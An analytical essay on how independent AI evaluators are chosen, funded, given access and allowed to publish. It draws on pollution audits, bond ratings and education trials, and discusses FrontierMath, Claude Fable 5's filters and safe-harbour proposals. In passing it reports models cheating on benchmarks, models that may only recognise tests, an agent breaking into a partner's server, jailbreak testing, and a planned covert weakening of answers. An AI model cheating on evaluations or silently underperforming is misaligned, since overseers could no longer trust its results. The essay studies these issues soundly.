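Developers do not always audit for cheating. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic reported pass rates of nearly 100% on Cybench in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 without checking how the model got its answers. If cheating was as rare as in NIST's audit, the score would barely change. If 37% of the passes involved cheating, the pass rate without cheating would be about 63%. Since Cybench measures a dangerous ability, leaving out the audit could have made the model look more dangerous than it was, which is the opposite of what a company hiding risks would want.

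METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Five months later, Gray Swan ranked GPT-6.2 Sol among the models that cheat least. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between the two versions, or Gray Swan's everyday tasks may elicit less cheating than METR's long coding tasks do. Running both versions on both sets of tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

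### Driverless cars

Safety claims are easier to check when people already count the harm. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles. Waymo chose the human comparison, which affects the result but not enough to reverse it. If Waymo had set the human crash rate 50% too high, its cars would still have had 73% fewer injury crashes.

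A 2024 study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re provides a partial check. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, Swiss Re counted two insurance claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 92%. With only two claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, a range that includes Waymo's 82%. The study was not independent, because Waymo employees co-wrote it.

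The ten-point difference between the two figures is not an evaluation gap that counts against Waymo either. If someone drives into the back of a stopped Waymo car and anyone is hurt, the crash counts in the company's total, but it will usually lead to a claim against the other driver. The reduction in claims should therefore be larger than the reduction in crashes if human drivers cause many of the collisions.

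Outsiders can investigate such differences because US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and police and insurers keep their own records. But when an AI agent deletes a colleague's file or breaks into a test partner's server, the only record may be in transcripts that its developer holds.

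## Who pays and appoints the evaluator

Police and insurers record car crashes whether or not the carmaker wants them to, but someone has to hire the people who test an AI model. If the developer hires them, they may lose the next contract by writing an unflattering report. This pressure exists even if the developer never threatens anyone, because it can rehire the evaluators whose reports it liked.

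Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator $150,000 on average. Softening the report pays whenever

expected cost of an honest report > chance of being caught × penalty

To make honesty worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $7.5 million if the chance of being caught were 2%, but only $750,000 if it were 20%. A reformer can therefore take the choice of evaluator away from the client, check the evaluator's work more often, or do both.

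### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 the more polluting factories have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

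Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
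2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

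For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

They averaged the errors for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two figures. An auditor whose readings all matched the re-checks scored zero.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

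| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the old system also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the re-checks did, and the new system removed about 70% of this evaluation gap.

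In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the re-checks, the improvement was of similar size but too uncertain to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the estimated reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers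 it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers believed those readings were genuine.

Because each plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Only the accuracy pay started at a different time. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the pay helped, but auditors also learned then how accurate their first-year readings had been, and the researchers reassigned auditors that year. The evidence that the re-checks helped is weaker, because auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system but not at plants in the new one. The data can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment.

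The parts probably depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor will skimp on the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues helped design the system they tested, so their study is a developer evaluation too. Random assignment and the colleges' measurements left them less room to influence the result than most developers have. The old system was also very bad, so the same reform might achieve less where auditors already do careful work.

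In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, with neither the regulator nor the auditors having any say. J-PAL, the research network to which all four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Random assignment and fixed payment are the only two parts without separate evidence, so we can't predict from the experiment how well they would work without the others.

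### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bond.

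Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this to estimate the effect of payment on bonds issued between 1971 and 1978:

effect of issuer payment = (S&P − Moody's, after the switch) − (S&P − Moody's, before it)

Any change in the economy or in the quality of the bonds should affect both agencies' ratings and cancel out when the two are compared. Before 1974, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

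S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers it had more reason to please. In the journal version (2012), those are bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

The payment clearly changed the ratings, but the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that once issuers were paying them, agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. Bonsall argues that a company shares more private information with an agency when the two have a contract. If so, S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully, but private information could matter most for weaker companies, which are among those whose ratings rose.

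*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds are more likely to be rated by agencies that already tend to favour the issuer, and that issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings default more often, though investors partly protect themselves by demanding higher interest.

An issuer that chooses which rating to publish can inflate its bond's rating, even if every agency is honest and receives the same fee. If three agencies rate a bond with independent errors and the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the errors.

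### How England's education trials appoint evaluators

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) already worked differently in education. According to its *Evaluators Guide* (2025), the EEF invites bids from a panel of universities and research organisations. The published list of panel members includes Durham University, RAND and the Institute for Fiscal Studies. At least two EEF staff score the first applications, and at least two score the detailed proposals. The EEF then appoints the evaluator and pays it in stages as it completes the work.

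The developer has no part in choosing the evaluator but can influence the evaluation afterwards. The developer, the evaluator and the EEF make the main design decisions together in meetings that the EEF chairs. The developer can also comment on the trial plan, the analysis plan and the final report, which two outside reviewers will already have seen. This involvement can be useful, because a developer can point out that a trial will measure the wrong thing, but it also lets the developer press for a favourable test.

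Nevill reports in *Do EEF trials meet the new 'gold standard'?* that two EEF evaluations fell through because the developer refused an independent evaluator. The EEF had commissioned 121 evaluations by then, so such refusals can't have changed its average results much. By contrast, a 2016 review that Nevill discusses found that 12 of 27 US mathematics trials that met the Clearinghouse's standards had an author with ties to the developer.

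Evaluators also depend on the EEF. Panel members want more of its contracts, and the EEF expects each of them to apply for at least one a year. Evaluators need its agreement to change a trial's design or analysis. The EEF also pays to deliver many of the programmes, so it has some reason to hope they succeed. But if this put much pressure on evaluators, the median effect would probably be higher than 0.01. The EEF re-runs the main analysis itself, usually after publication, which makes it harder for an evaluator to skew a result unnoticed.

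### How AI evaluators are funded

No AI evaluator gets its work by lottery, the way the auditors in Gujarat did. Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI and CAISI, so a developer can't cut off their money. But governments have interests too, as the dispute over CAISI's tests of DeepSeek showed.

METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it computing credits and free access to models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, also started with charitable grants. Neither would lose a fee by publishing unfavorable results, but both need companies' cooperation to test a model before its release.

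Gray Swan sells AI security products, and AI developers have sponsored its public contests to break models' safeguards. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models ranked best in Gray Swan's table of cheating rates in December 2026. Because of these ties, Gray Swan does not meet a strict definition of independence. The ties don't show that the ranking is biased, and the gap between OpenAI's models and the worst ones is too large for a slight preference to explain. But the order among the top few models would be more convincing from an evaluator without such ties.

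Some reformers want nonprofit evaluators that are funded by a mix of companies, governments and donors, don't depend on any single funder, and have no company on the board. This would reduce the pressure from any one developer, but developers could still favour lenient evaluators unless someone else assigned the work.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit, also takes commissions. When it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's record score in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder but did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

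After a public complaint, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

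Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch conceded that its contract did not prevent it from telling them that an AI company was paying.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to Epoch's reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that raised the complaint. A company could also gain from having the answers without training on them, by comparing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

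No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch later reported a much lower score for the released o3 than OpenAI had announced. The harm was to readers, who for weeks thought the benchmark was independent of the company with the record score and so could not allow for that company's advantage.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors, before they took part, who was paying and who would have access, and to tell the public too. It has since reported results on the held-back set separately, as it did for GPT-5.4. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, so the benchmark still depends on a company whose models it ranks. Epoch AI keeps the solutions to the held-back set private, but a company that has the problems could still pay mathematicians to solve them.

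### Skill and the evaluators' own interests

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may have too few staff or too little skill. FrontierMath is some evidence of this, because Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI supplied the money and technical expertise. Bonsall's findings also suggest that a paying client may share more of the information an evaluator needs.

Developers' money doesn't guarantee good work, though. In Gujarat, plants paid auditors too little to cover proper measurements, while the central fund paid nearly twice as much. How much evaluators are paid is separate from who pays them. No study appears to compare the accuracy of AI evaluators who take developers' money with that of evaluators who don't, so nobody knows how large the loss of skill would be.

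Independent evaluators can also gain from a particular result. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI may raise money more easily after an alarming report. A little-known laboratory gets more attention for showing that a famous model fails than for confirming the company's score. An evaluator may be reluctant to abandon a position it has taken in public.

Direct evidence of such bias among AI evaluators is lacking. The closest is from animal studies of statins, where researchers without industry money reported much larger benefits than those with it. This suggests that people with nothing to sell can still produce inflated results, though those results were strikingly good rather than strikingly bad. Some AI evaluators have also chosen not to tell a dramatic story. METR could have publicized its 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as a striking result but called it unreliable, and AISI accepted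 part of the blame for the July 2026 incident. These few cases can't show how evaluators usually behave.

Random re-checks can expose errors that favour either side, and they are easier to do in AI than in a factory. A second team could re-run a random fifth of an evaluator's tasks on the same model and mark the answers without knowing the first team's scores. This would catch careless runs and biased marking, but not a biased choice of tests, because the second team would repeat the same ones.

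## What access and publishing rights AI evaluators have

A second team can re-run an evaluator's tests only if the developer lets it use the model. Anyone can buy access to most leading models, but the developer still decides which version testers use, which requests its filters block and how much of the model's reasoning they see. It can change any of these at short notice.

An outside evaluator needs six things to reach a finding that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. The error that follows depends on which one is missing:

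| Missing condition | Error that follows |
|---|---|
| The same model that the public or the developer uses | The result describes another product, as when Arena's voters rated a version of Llama 4 that Meta had not released |
| Enough time and computation | The evaluator misses rare failures and abilities that need long attempts, so the model looks both weaker and safer than it is |
| A version without added filters, when the test measures ability | Blocked answers count as inability |
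| Records of the model's reasoning | The evaluator can't tell whether a model behaved well or merely recognised the test |
| Protection from account bans and lawsuits | Researchers avoid the riskiest subjects, and serious flaws go unreported |
| The right to publish without approval | The developer can hold back unfavourable findings |

Blocking unfavourable reports inflates the published results, just as rejecting failed trials does in a journal. If a developer blocked every report less favourable than the true value, the remaining reports would be too favourable by 0.8 standard errors on average.

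Testing time matters most when the evaluator finds nothing. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards in general. If discoveries come at random, that result is still consistent with an average of one discovery every 330 hours or so. Finding nothing in only 100 hours would be consistent with one every 33 hours. The evaluator's skill also matters, since the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window.

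### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and several evaluators could not test it fully. Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of approved partners, so most outside evaluators had no unfiltered version to test.

The filters are smaller AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building advanced AI models, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request the filters caught. Evaluators who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal instead, unless they chose to have Opus answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, which evaluators had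 to search to find out which model had done the work.

Vals AI published its results in two forms. For the science questions of GPQA Diamond, they can be set beside the figure for Mythos in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026):

| Model and method of counting | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic's result) | 94.1% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering what Fable refused (Vals AI) | 93.2% |
| Fable 5, with refusals counted as failures (Vals AI) | 55.6% |

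The evaluation gap is therefore 0.9 points if Opus's answers count and 38.5 points if they don't. The larger figure is a poor measure of how much science Fable knows, but it matters to a biologist who needs Fable itself to answer. The smaller figure is also misleading, because Opus supplied the correct answers to about 75 of the 198 questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company let Opus answer when Fable refused, because refusals were so common on biology and security questions. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered Fable's score on the company's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

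A third method is to leave out the tasks on which Opus stepped in. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, excluded those tasks for every model it compared. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On all tasks, including those where Opus took over, Fable scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. The evaluators said that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but the published averages fit a share nearer 15%, so the two figures probably count different things.

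ARC Prize did not run its verified tests on Fable and Mythos. It has to send its secret puzzles to the developer's servers to run them, so it requires every company to agree to keep no copy. Anthropic kept all requests and answers for these models for at least 30 days and did not offer an exemption. ARC Prize has since published results for the later Fable 5.2.

Anthropic considered the model good enough at hacking and biology to help people cause serious harm, and it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly. It therefore set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because somebody who finds a minor way past the filters will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic kept the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find requests blocked by mistake, and it promised not to train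 models on the data.

Anthropic also expected few people to notice the filters, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Evaluators ran into them more often because benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science and hacking than ordinary use does. Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and security questions.

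These reasons justify keeping an unfiltered model from the public, but they are weaker grounds for withholding it from vetted evaluators. Anthropic gave some outside testers versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so the restrictions fell mainly on evaluators it had not chosen.

An outside evaluator needs access to both versions to measure how much the filters lower scores. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic, which had both, got 88.0% with Mythos and 84.3% with Fable, and Opus took over in 20.9% of Fable's attempts. If the filters changed nothing in the other attempts, Opus scored about 18 points lower than Mythos on the ones it took over.

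### Hidden limits and changing filters

Under one of the original safeguards, Fable was to give a weaker answer, without saying so, when somebody asked for help building advanced AI models. This would have been harder for an evaluator to deal with than a refusal. In the original wording, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic worried that its model would speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

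*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected and that, the day after launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. Under the original policy, an evaluator could not have told whether a weak answer was deliberate or showed a lack of ability. Results would have been least reliable on tests of whether AI can do AI research, which safety researchers particularly want to measure.

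The visible filters also kept changing. Three days after launch, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, an update cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%. The product was called Fable 5 throughout, so readers need the test dates to compare two of its scores.

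The next version had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench score of 85.0%, or 79.0% if every attempt that needed another model counts as a failure. Of the 267 attempts, 23 needed another model, and the difference between the scores implies that about 16 of those 23 succeeded.

The harness can change how often the filters trigger. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks on one biology benchmark when it ran in a harness called Pi, but 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Two outside evaluators could get very different scores from the same model and questions, even if neither made a mistake.

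### Safe harbours and auditing standards

A ban can disrupt research more than a refusal, because it can end a whole project rather than spoil one test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies' terms of service prohibit research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

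Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's published rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Since an attacker could pretend to be a researcher, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal, though they would lose time waiting.

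The evidence that fear of bans distorts research comes mainly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who describe people choosing milder attacks to study or sharing findings only with close contacts. These accounts make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is. Safe harbours also wouldn't have solved the Fable problem, because they protect a researcher's account but don't remove the model's filters.

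In 2025 Longpre and a wider group of researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on reporting practices in software security. Researchers would use a standard form, companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and protect those who submit them, and a shared channel would pass each report to every developer it might affect. The shared channel matters because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

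Evaluators have also begun to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public, and no sponsor can delay them. The policy also caps the cost of a run on its semi-private tasks at $10,000. The GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,000 to $50,000, so either ARC Prize makes exceptions or those totals cover more than a semi-private run.

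An evaluator can enforce such terms only by refusing to test, as ARC Prize did with Fable. Readers then have no independent result on that benchmark, which may suit a developer that expected a poor score.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, proposed a more demanding arrangement in 2026. Its auditors would check a company's safety and security claims using non-public information, and would examine the company's practices as well as its models. AVERI describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The security firm RockCyber summarises its recommendations:

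| Level | Feasible now? | AVERI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes | Baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Partly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | No | None yet |

The audits that are feasible today depend partly on the company's honesty. Deeper access would help auditors avoid missing dangers and raising false alarms, but more people would then be able to leak the model or ways of attacking it.

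### What the law requires

No major jurisdiction gives outside researchers a general right to test an AI model. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. The Code of Practice of July 2025 does, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

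Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. A company can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

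After a model's release, signatories to the Code also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's reasoning. They agree not to take action against these evaluators over their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

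These terms address most of the six conditions, but the developer selects the evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify how much access is enough. A company in Anthropic's position could comply by giving a few chosen evaluators an unfiltered model and everyone else a filtered one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could report that no outsider took part. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees but not outside evaluators.

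New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but lets them decide whether outsiders test their models.

At the federal level, access depends largely on agreements between companies and the government. When the US lifted its export controls on Fable, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They could also test the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the industry, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The promise doesn't mention a right to publish results, or any access for evaluators outside government.

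### Secret questions and open methods

An evaluator with full access to a model still has to decide how much of its own test to reveal. Keeping questions secret, as CAISI does with PortBench, helps keep them out of training data but makes them hard for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose separating a benchmark's content from its design. The questions, answers and scoring rules would stay secret, but the evaluator would publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps questions still in use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university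 grades.

Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI than in a school exam. A pupil may remember a few questions, but testing a commercial model means sending every question in full to the developer's computers. Truong and colleagues therefore say that evaluators must keep replacing the hidden questions, which is expensive and makes old and new scores harder to compare.

Keeping the scoring rules secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the weights favour one model. Readers could judge the weights in CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro only because CAISI disclosed them. The argument for secrecy is that a developer who knows that mathematics makes up half the score will concentrate on mathematics instead of improving the model more broadly.

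ARC Prize's benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to developers' servers and acknowledges that some may leak over time. It publishes results for individual public games, but only total scores for the non-public ones.

Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal a leak, but only a large one. Before ARC Prize verifies a score that an outside team has submitted for ARC-AGI-3, the two scores must be within 15 points of each other. Suppose a program would score 60% on both sets, but has obtained the answers to a share q of the hidden tasks. Its hidden score rises by

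q × (100 − 60) points

The program stays within the limit until q exceeds 37.5%. For ARC-AGI-2, where the limit is 3 points, q can reach 7.5%. If the program has also memorised public tasks, both scores rise and the comparison may show nothing.

Evaluators could make secret questions easier to check by publishing a random sample after each round of testing and replacing those questions with new ones. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty question. But the evaluator has to pay for 50 new questions each time, and outsiders learn about faults only after the scores are out.

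In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends as much openness as possible by default. According to a summary from AISI, the Canadian institute would still withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking. For tests that use such material, the evaluator could let a second vetted team inspect the questions in private, though that team might also leak them.
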